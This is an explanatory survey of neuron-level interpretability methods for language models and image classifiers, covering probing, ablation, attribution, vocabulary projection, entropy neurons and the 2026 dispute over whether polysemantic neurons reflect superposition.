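Low-ranked neurons also carry some information about a concept. A probe that predicted English parts of speech from all the neurons in a translation model was right 93.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 89.1% when retrained on only the top 10% of neurons, and 80.6% when retrained on only the bottom 10%.

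### Testing sets of neurons without retraining

Ranking neurons by weight doesn't identify the best set of a given size. Testing every set is impractical, since a layer with 768 neurons has about 2.2 trillion sets of five. A greedy search, which starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, takes less computation. But even this would require training about 38,400 probes to choose 50 neurons for one concept.

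Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a probe that needs training only once. They modelled the activations h for each value v of a grammatical attribute, such as past or present tense, with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions:

p(h | v) = N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(h | u) p(u)

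μᵥ holds the average activation of every neuron for the value v, and Σᵥ describes how the neurons vary together. The second line is Bayes' rule, which turns the model of the activations into a prediction of the value (u runs over all possible values). To get the probe for neurons 3 and 17 alone, it is enough to keep their two entries in μᵥ and the matching rows and columns in Σᵥ. The greedy search can then test any set almost immediately.

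They applied this to the last layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages. In English, two neurons largely separated present from past tense. On average, about 35 of the layer's 768 neurons provided most of the information about an attribute that 50 would. For fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, the figure was about 10. The BERT neurons are residual-stream coordinates, so it is hard to tell whether 35 is unusually few without running the same search on a randomly rotated copy of the layer.

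Torroba Hennigen and colleagues relied mainly on mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the value, because accuracy can be misleading. Their Latin probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have been about as accurate, and the mutual information was close to zero.

The method's weakness is its assumption that activations are Gaussian, which is false for many neurons. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) tested an alternative probe on random sets of BERT's dimensions. The new probe beat the Gaussian one in half of cases with sets of 10 dimensions and in 99% of cases with sets of 250. The Gaussian probe therefore seems adequate for small sets, which matter most for studying individual neurons.

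### How much of the work the probe does

A probe can learn to perform a task itself instead of finding an answer the model has already computed. If the activations identify the word, a probe can do well by memorizing the usual answer for each word. This can work for parts of speech because most words usually have the same one. On Dalvi and colleagues' English data, giving each word its most frequent part of speech was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the probe on the translation model.

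Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to test for this. In a control task, each word gets a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be 3 and "run" always 1. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only predict them by memorizing words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. Another with 92% and 60% has a selectivity of 32 points, and its result is better evidence about the model even though its accuracy is lower.

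Researchers who ranked neurons with a probe usually tested the ranking by training the same kind of probe on the top k neurons and measuring its accuracy. High accuracy could then be due to a good ranking or a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by testing each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They compared seven rankings: those from the linear probe, the Gaussian probe and the difference in means, each in normal and reversed order, and a random one. They ran the tests on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT.

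In almost half of the combinations, the normal rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own best neurons, and in other cases the linear probe won by just as wide a margin. Comparing the accuracy of two complete methods would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which one ranks neurons better.

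With the probe held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking was best for larger ones. Ranking by difference in means usually did worse than both. The Gaussian probe had lower selectivity for sets above a certain size, so some of its accuracy came from memorizing words.

The methods ranked differently when Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses the neurons. They shifted the top neurons' activations from one value of a concept towards another, such as from singular to plural, and checked whether the predicted word changed in number but otherwise stayed the same. For Spanish in layer 2, this happened in 35% of predictions with 60 neurons chosen by difference in means, 28% with 110 neurons from the linear ranking, and 19% with 100 from the Gaussian ranking. They conclude that the neurons that encode a concept overlap with those the model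 uses for it, but are not the same.

Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to its difference in means. A ranking based on that difference therefore picks the neurons that the test moves furthest. In a second model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well. The distinction between encoded and used information still holds, because high probing accuracy did not guarantee a large effect on the output.

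### Probes with only a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited the probe to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is one neuron and a threshold. A probe this small has little room to memorize words. For small k, they used an algorithm that can prove that no other set of candidate neurons fits better, so a poor result can't be due to a poor ranking of the candidates. But they first narrowed down the candidates by difference in means, which could exclude neurons that are useful only in combination.

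"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for neurons matching more than 100 concepts in the MLP layers of seven Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the clearest single-neuron matches were for properties of a whole passage, such as being in French, being written in the programming language Go, or coming from a US patent. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model activated on it only in Go code.

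Gurnee and colleagues then fixed such neurons at zero, one at a time. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest, which has about 524,000 neurons, it raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

Even these neurons don't match their labels exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues say the neurons appear monosemantic but stress that this is hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to show up in a sample.

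Precision and recall help to interpret an imperfect match. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron represents something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the largest model fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron represents something narrower than the label, as with one that fired on most verbs but not passive ones. The neuron in the 1,000-token example falls short on both, so its concept probably only partly overlaps with the label.

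Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. The neuron in the example fired on 10 of the 950 tokens without the concept, or about 1%. If the concept held on only 5 of 10,000 tokens, the same neuron would fire correctly on about 3 of them and incorrectly on about 105 others. Its precision would fall from 75% to 3% with no change in its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but in the raw counts, titles made up less than half of its activations and section headings made up the rest.

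A similar problem arose with 21 compound words, such as "social security". Many single neurons distinguished a compound word almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But in a much larger body of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The probe data had not included those phrases, so they did not count as errors in the ranking.

A concept may need several neurons for at least three reasons. The neurons may be polysemantic and identify the concept only in combination. They may each cover one part of it, such as athletes in one sport. Or the concept may combine simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues' example is a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. If only one neuron fires for each example, the neurons probably cover separate parts. This test could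 help explain the dozens of noun neurons in Dalvi and colleagues' study, but it can't distinguish the other two explanations from each other.

### Ranking neurons in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old or small. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) looked for neurons tied to five programming languages in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model trained for coding.

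Yin and colleagues first tried LAPE, a method developed for human languages that selects neurons that fire mostly in one or a few languages. The selected neurons failed an ablation test in Llama. Setting the supposed JavaScript neurons to zero raised the share of JavaScript problems the model solved from 40.9% to 47.1%. Setting the supposed Python neurons to zero lowered the Python score from 46.3% to 42.8%, but lowered the JavaScript score much further, to 26.0%. The researchers suggest that features shared across programming languages, such as loops, variable names and operators, mislead the method.

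They replaced it with a score based partly on the output:

PLS(n, L) = average over code samples s in language L of |aₙ(s)| × |∂loss(s)/∂aₙ(s)|

Here aₙ(s) is the neuron's activation, and the derivative estimates how much the prediction loss changes when the activation changes slightly. Their product is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero. Because the formula uses absolute values, a neuron that makes predictions worse can score as high as one that improves them. Yin and colleagues kept neurons whose score in one language was at least 1.5 times as high as in any other, and selected from the top 1%.

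The selected neurons made up less than 0.7% of those in Llama and 0.5% in Qwen. Setting a language's neurons to zero sharply reduced performance in that language and had little effect on the others. This is better evidence than a match with labels, though a test that removes neurons favors a score that estimates the effect of removing them.

The number of neurons per language is harder to interpret. Llama had 4,656 for Python and 315 for Go, and Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger activations on Python code. The score doesn't correct for this, so we can't conclude from these counts that nearly fifteen times as many neurons specialize in Python.

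## Measuring what a neuron does to the output

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that response. Its activation hᵢ depends on the neuron's input, but its influence also depends on its output vector vᵢ and on what later layers do with it. Suppose a neuron fires on every plural noun, and another neuron always cancels its output by adding the opposite vector. A probe would identify the first neuron as a perfect plural detector, but removing both neurons would not change the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov found a milder form of this gap between the information that is encoded and the information the model uses. To find out what a neuron does, researchers remove it, estimate its contribution from gradients, or use its weights to work out which words it makes more likely.

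### Removing a neuron

Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation at some value, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The simplest value is zero, which takes the whole contribution hᵢvᵢ out of the residual stream. But if a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, later layers have adapted to a contribution of about 5vᵢ, and zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation h̄ᵢ over some collection of text instead:

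x′ = x + (h̄ᵢ − hᵢ)vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream just after the neuron's layer, and x′ is the same vector after the ablation. The ablation keeps the constant part of the neuron's contribution and removes only its variation from token to token.

Mean ablation can do more damage than zeroing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found this in image classifiers. This is likely because their units used ReLU, so many were probably at zero on most inputs and rarely near their mean. Other researchers clip the activation, lowering it to the mean only when it is higher, or, like Huang and colleagues, replace it with its value from another input. Each variant measures something slightly different, so their effects are hard to compare.

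In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used zero ablation to look for units that track grammatical number. In hard sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy" although "cars" is closer. They counted the model as correct when it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet", so guessing would score 50%. They zeroed each of the model's 1,300 units (two layers of 650) one at a time. Only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance.

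| Sentences | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | fell by less than 10% |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | fell by less than 10% | 54.2% |
| "the boys greet" | 100% | fell by less than 10% | fell by less than 10% |
| Sentences from a corpus | 93.9% | 75.3% | fell by less than 10% |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Unit 988 had no large effect on the corpus sentences, so a test on ordinary text alone would have missed it.

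Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units keep the number in memory. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell C, which changes at every word t:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ lie between 0 and 1, and C̃ₜ is a candidate for the new content. At the subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens if the noun is singular, and that of unit 776 opens if it is plural. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 for most of the way to the verb, so "cars" cannot overwrite "boy". Unit 1150 is active from the subject to the verb, and its connections to these gates are exceptionally strong and have the signs needed to hold the memory. Because activity, wiring and ablation all support it, this account of the number units is one of the best-supported accounts of single neurons in a language model. The main findings also held in copies of the model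 trained from other random starting points.

In short sentences such as "the boys greet the guy", removing any single unit had little effect. A linear probe that excluded units 776 and 988 could still extract the subject's number until the next noun arrived, so other units also carried it. Lakretz and colleagues then found ten more units whose output weights separate singular from plural verbs. These units track the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when the subject is right next to the verb. Zeroing all ten at once lowered accuracy on the short sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten. Removing one unit had little effect because the others compensated for its loss.

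Backup units are a general problem for ablation because, as with probing, there are far too many sets of units to test. Even this small model has more than 10²⁸ sets of twelve. Researchers have to guess a promising set first, as Lakretz and colleagues did from the output weights, and then compare it with random sets of the same size. If ablating one neuron has a weak effect, as with the French neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' largest model, the neuron may matter little or other units may be compensating for its loss.

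### Following the gradient from a baseline

Attribution estimates each neuron's contribution without removing it. The method called integrated gradients compares the actual activations h with a baseline b, usually all zeros. Let F be the output of interest, such as the probability of the correct answer:

Attrᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(h − b)) / ∂hᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activations move in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. At each point on this path, the gradient is the rate at which F would change if neuron i's activation rose slightly. The integral averages these rates, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in the neuron's activation. In practice, a researcher computes the gradient at perhaps 20 evenly spaced points and takes the mean.

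A small example shows why the path is useful. Let F = min(1, h₁ + h₂), with both activations at 1, so that either neuron alone is enough to bring F to 1. Zeroing one of them leaves F unchanged, so ablation gives both an effect of zero. The gradient at the actual activations is also zero, so a score that multiplies activation by gradient there, like the one Yin and colleagues used, would be zero too. On the path, F rises with each neuron until α reaches 0.5 and stays flat afterwards. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and each neuron gets an attribution of 0.5. The attributions add up to 1, the total change in F, as they always do with integrated gradients. One pass along the path covers all the neurons in a layer. Newer methods such as RelP change the rules for passing gradients back through the network.

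The results depend on the baseline, and the halfway states on the path may not resemble anything the model normally computes. The scores can also be hard to interpret. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, which seemed to store individual facts and so offered a way to edit them. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), Balogh repeated the procedure on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-ranked for at least 16 of the prompts, so it is very unlikely that any of them stores one particular fact. When Balogh zeroed the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt, the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average.

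Balogh concludes that integrated gradients does not distinguish influence from storage, and leaves open whether this also applies to BERT. The increase is hard to reconcile with the attributions, since a neuron with a large positive attribution should support the answer. Either the ranking included neurons with strongly negative attributions, or removing 20 neurons together had an effect that the integration path did not predict. In both cases, interpreting the attributions required an ablation.

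### Turning the output vector into a list of words

Because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, its weights alone contain some information about its effect. At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix U holds one vector uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary, and the model scores a token by multiplying uₜ with the final residual stream. Vocabulary projection puts the neuron's output vector in the place of the residual stream:

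zₜ = vᵢ · uₜ

A positive activation promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest, and a negative activation does the reverse. Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 that a neuron's output vector can promote a small set of related words. The projection leaves out the final normalization and everything that later layers do with the vector, so it is most reliable for neurons in the last layers.

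Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) used such word lists to describe neurons by their effects. They also tried listing the tokens whose probability rose most when they increased the neuron's activation. Descriptions from either list captured a neuron's effect on the output better than descriptions based on the text that activates it. Combining output-based and input-based descriptions worked best, as one would expect if what activates a neuron can differ from its effect on the output.

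For a polysemantic neuron, the word list is often a jumble. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to split the neuron's vector into several directions that each have a clear list. They use kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for most of the spread:

Kurt(z) = average over t of ((zₜ − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If 10 of 1,000 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is 95, and if 500 of them score 1, it is −2. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this signal on neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts. The median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

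Their method, ROTATE, needs no text:

1. It looks for a vector v, of the same length as the neuron's weight vector w, that minimizes −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v). The first term rewards a high kurtosis, and the rest penalizes moving away from w.
2. It masks the tokens that gave v its high kurtosis, so that the next search has to find others.
3. It repeats the search, 50 times in the main experiments, and calls each result a vocabulary channel.

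The same steps work on a neuron's input weights, and the words then indicate what activates the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each input channel and wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. In Llama, the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts for 71% of channels in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. The figures for Gemma's two layers were 46% and 47%. The rate was 33–49% for sparse-autoencoder features matched to the same neurons and 17–25% for a random baseline.

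Ablation gave cleaner results. Removing a channel from the input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on others. This partly follows from the method, because the researchers assigned each text to the channel with which it had the largest product. To test the output side, they inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and counted the words it produced. Removing a channel made its words 87–90% rarer. Removing a different channel of the same neuron made them 14–24% more common on average, though with a very wide spread.

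For neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma, the method separates two roles that a single word list would have mixed. Its positive pole responds to technical text about negation and minus signs and promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". Its negative pole responds to phrases like "it wasn't until 1817" and promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

Avrahamy and colleagues then merged each neuron's channels into one description and had a language model judge whether it or a competing description better explained an activation. Their descriptions won 63–69% of comparisons with Transluce's descriptions of the same Llama neurons on moderately strong activations. On the strongest activations, their descriptions nearly tied with ones that combine top examples and raw word lists. The describer also had each channel's top-activating examples, so the descriptions depend partly on data.

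In one check on a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97% of the channels' top words were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. The researchers take this as proof that the channels do more than reorder the raw list. But a rank near the middle also means the neuron's full vector does not particularly promote those words, so a channel may describe a part of the neuron that the other parts largely cancel.

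### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have almost no word list because they act on the whole output at once. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE cannot capture them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how one such group, the entropy neurons, works. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

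Entropy neurons work through the normalization step just before the unembedding, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. For example, if the stream is (3, 4, 0) and the unembedding ignores the third coordinate, rescaling the vector from length 5 to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, the length becomes 13 and rescaling gives about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two coordinates are now 38% of what they were without the neuron, but their ratio is the same. All token scores therefore shrink by the same factor, which keeps their order and makes the probabilities more even.

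In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the 768 directions to nearly zero, and the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues selected write almost exclusively to these directions. To test whether the neurons act through normalization, they mean-ablated each one twice, once normally and once with the normalization factor held at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made the effect of ablation much smaller for entropy neurons but barely changed it for 100 random neurons. Normalization explained about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so other routes matter in those models.

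Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its role is clearest in repeated text, where a model can usually copy the next token from earlier on. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the repetition, clipped the neuron to its average activation from the first pass. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. When they disabled attention heads that detect repetition, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its first-pass level, which shows that part of its input comes from those heads. They also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall frequency of tokens, which is a reasonable guess when a model has no better information.

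In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying when the context is false. A typical prompt states that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then asks for the language. In Phi-1.5, mean-ablating 12 entropy neurons turned 0.4% of the answers based on the model's own knowledge into copies of the context, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% became copies, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Both results fit the hypothesis, but these neurons determine very few answers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some sparse-autoencoder features also change entropy through the same normalization step.

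Balogh tries to interpret the entire last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and names 27 of its 3,072 neurons. Seven "consensus" neurons usually fire on predictable text. On average, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token when at most four of them fire and lowers it when five or more do. Another 20 neurons form an "exception handler" for the 11% of tokens on which neuron 2123 is strongly active. Five of these 20 supply 54% of the size of the layer's output on those tokens, but zeroing them raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.2%. Ten others supply 23%, and zeroing them raises perplexity by 1.3%.

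Four of the 20 neurons have the same index numbers as entropy neurons in Stolfo and colleagues' study of the same layer. This could explain why such large outputs have so little effect on perplexity, but it also casts doubt on some of Balogh's labels. Balogh says that neurons 2123 and 2910 push the output towards function words such as "the" and "in", and that neurons 584 and 2378 suppress wrong candidates. If these neurons write almost exclusively to directions that the unembedding ignores, they mainly affect confidence, and a list of their top words is misleading. Balogh's study also covers only one layer of a 124-million-parameter model. Balogh found no comparable structure in the other 11 layers, could not interpret the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons individually, and only predicts that the last layers of deeper models are similar.

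### Legible neurons and important neurons

Neuron 2123 is the most informative single neuron in Balogh's account, since its activation shows whether the exception handler is active. Yet zeroing it changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Morcos and colleagues found the same mismatch in image classifiers, which they studied with a measure of how selective a unit is for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

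μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. If selective units did most of the work, removing them should hurt most. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

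Backup units may explain part of this. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units, but that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed many units together. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos add that ablation tests only whether a trained network depends on its selective units, not whether it had to develop them to learn. They therefore trained networks with a loss term that raises or lowers selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data. So a unit that can be removed from a trained network without harm may have been useful earlier in training.

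The evidence from language models is thinner. Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from their recurrent translation and language models in two orders, starting either with the neurons most important to the model or with those most closely tied to linguistic properties. Removing the important neurons first hurt performance more. This is to be expected, because that ranking was made to find important neurons, but it shows that the neurons most closely tied to linguistic properties are not the ones that matter most to these models' performance.

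Averages can also understate the importance of a neuron with a clear label, because such a neuron often matters for only a small share of text. If removing a neuron doubles the loss on one token in a thousand, the average loss rises by only about 0.1%. Removing unit 988 from Lakretz and colleagues' model had no large effect on their corpus sentences, but it left the model little better than chance at choosing the verb form in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets".

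## Whether one neuron carries one concept

A label such as "French text" explains a neuron only if the neuron doesn't also respond to unrelated things, and many neurons seem to respond to several. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such mixtures has been superposition. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to propose that explanation, argued that it was wrong. The dispute that followed is about both the evidence and what should count as one concept.

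### Storing more concepts than there are neurons

The superposition argument, which took its present form in 2022, starts from the fact that most concepts are absent from most text. If every concept had its own neuron, nearly all neurons would be idle at any given moment. A network could therefore use fewer neurons by letting concepts share them, as long as concepts that share a neuron rarely occur together.

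Two neurons are enough to store three concepts in this way. Suppose each concept sets the two activations to a different pair of values:

A: (1, 0)

B: (−1/2, √3/2)

C: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Drawn on paper, these are three arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that concept's arrow and sets negative results to zero. When only A is present, the three products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which become 1, 0 and 0, so there is no error. When A and B are both present, their arrows add up to (1/2, √3/2) and the products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the network detects both concepts, but at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the network detects nothing. Researchers call this error interference.

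The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and ignore C. Let p be the share of inputs on which each concept occurs, independently of the others, and let the error be the sum of squared differences between the detected strengths and the true ones. On average,

error with sharing = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

error without sharing = p

Sharing makes the error about 66 times smaller if each concept occurs on 1% of inputs, but it is slightly worse than ignoring C if each occurs on half.

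Larger networks have room for many more concepts. A space with n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but a huge number that are nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of around 1/√n, and k other concepts active at once cause interference of around √(k/n). In the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, 40 active concepts would change the measured strength of another by only about 0.1, where 1 is full strength.

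If networks work like this, most neurons should respond to several concepts. Concepts that rarely occur together should share neurons, because they interfere with each other least, but the groupings should otherwise be arbitrary. The same network trained from a different random starting point would probably group them differently. A list of what one neuron responds to would then contain little information about how the network works.

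But a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. Suppose a network stores only two concepts in two neurons, as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts because neither concept's direction lines up with a single neuron. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere with each other, and the network has enough dimensions for both.

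### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It activates on cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper co-written by Cammarata presented it as a clear case of unrelated concepts in one neuron. Cammarata now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, which published his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. In the essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or a car's front seen at an angle.

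This reading can be tested on objects that are neither cats nor cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames too, and that rounded shapes push the activation in the opposite direction. These cases are better evidence than a theme found among the top examples, because we wouldn't expect a cat-and-car detector to respond to a pool table.

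They don't show that the V shape explains the whole response. A cat's face could activate the neuron far more than an equally pointed paper cone, in which case part of the response would be specific to cats. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision of the essay, which says that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is their common feature. This leaves the claim that the neuron groups cats and cars for a reason, which is weaker than the claim that it detects only one thing.

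Cammarata makes a broader claim about the last layer of InceptionV1, where early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames weak tools and flaws in the architecture that made the late layers "overflow". After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the only problem had been too few neurons, it should have remained, since neither the number of concepts in the data nor the size of the model had changed. His explanation still resembles superposition, because an overflowing layer also has to hold more than fits into it. The two explanations differ on whether an overfull layer groups concepts arbitrarily.

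Other work on the same model supports the older view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. It is unclear how much this counts against Cammarata, because a successful split doesn't show that the pieces were unrelated. A sparse autoencoder could also split a V-shape detector into "V shapes on cats" and "V shapes on cars".

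### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and, during training, adds others related to what it already detects. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

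Another example shows that a link between a neuron's inputs can be easy to miss. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and a translation of the Bengali led back to "pr" as well. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's long review of the essay, quotes this case and Cammarata's list of reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic. The tools may be poor, the explanation may be poor, the network may have learned badly, the neuron may have branched out into related concepts, or superposition may have packed unrelated concepts together. Only the last reason requires the network to group things without regard to their meaning.

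Almost any two concepts can look related if the chain between them is long enough, which weakens recursive generalization as an explanation. In a later technical paper with Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. Tornadoes occur in Colorado and the two words have similar spellings, but neither link has to be the reason the neuron responds to both.

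However, recursive generalization is a claim about a neuron's history, so researchers can test it when developers have saved copies of a model during training. If it is correct, the "iy" neuron should start responding to "diy" in an earlier copy than to "do it yourself". Across many neurons, each new concept should be closer to those the neuron already detected than a randomly chosen concept would be. A few well-chosen chains can't establish this, because a researcher who inspects thousands of neurons will find some convincing ones by chance.

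### What the audits counted

The essay's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. According to the estimates thezvi quotes, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. According to Head Topics, the percentages depend on thresholds.

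A second figure comes from GPT-2 XL, whose neurons OpenAI described automatically in 2023. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, whereas he and his colleagues could interpret 1.7% in 2023. The new figure's sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap.

The 1.7% and the 70% measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions scored above 0.7 in the 2023 simulation test, while the 70% is the share judged to have one main meaning. A neuron with one meaning could score 0.2 on the test because its description was clumsy, and a neuron with one frequent meaning and several rare ones could score 0.8. Both figures come from the same model, but the 90% comes from a different one, Qwen3-32B, and counts poles rather than neurons, so thezvi rejects the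 idea that interpretability has jumped from 1.7% to 90%. A fairer comparison would run the 2023 test on new descriptions of those 500 neurons.

Counting poles instead of neurons can make a network look simpler than it is. In the example with three arrows, the first neuron is positive for A and negative for B and C, while the second is positive for B and negative for C. Three of the four poles (75%) therefore respond to exactly one concept, even though the two neurons store three concepts by superposition. Separating the poles is still reasonable, but a high percentage of single-concept poles doesn't rule out superposition.

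A neuron can also seem to have one "main job" when superposition has given it several unrelated concepts. If five such concepts activate a neuron 100, 5, 3, 2 and 1 times in a sample of text, the most common one accounts for 90% of the activations. Someone who reads a random selection of them could easily conclude that the neuron has one main job and a few odd exceptions. Because some concepts are far more common than others, an audit that weights concepts by how often they occur will tend to find one dominant concept in each neuron, whichever account is true. Cammarata describes the offshoots as related, which superposition would not predict, but that judgment is the hardest part of the audit to check.

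### The critics and the technical paper

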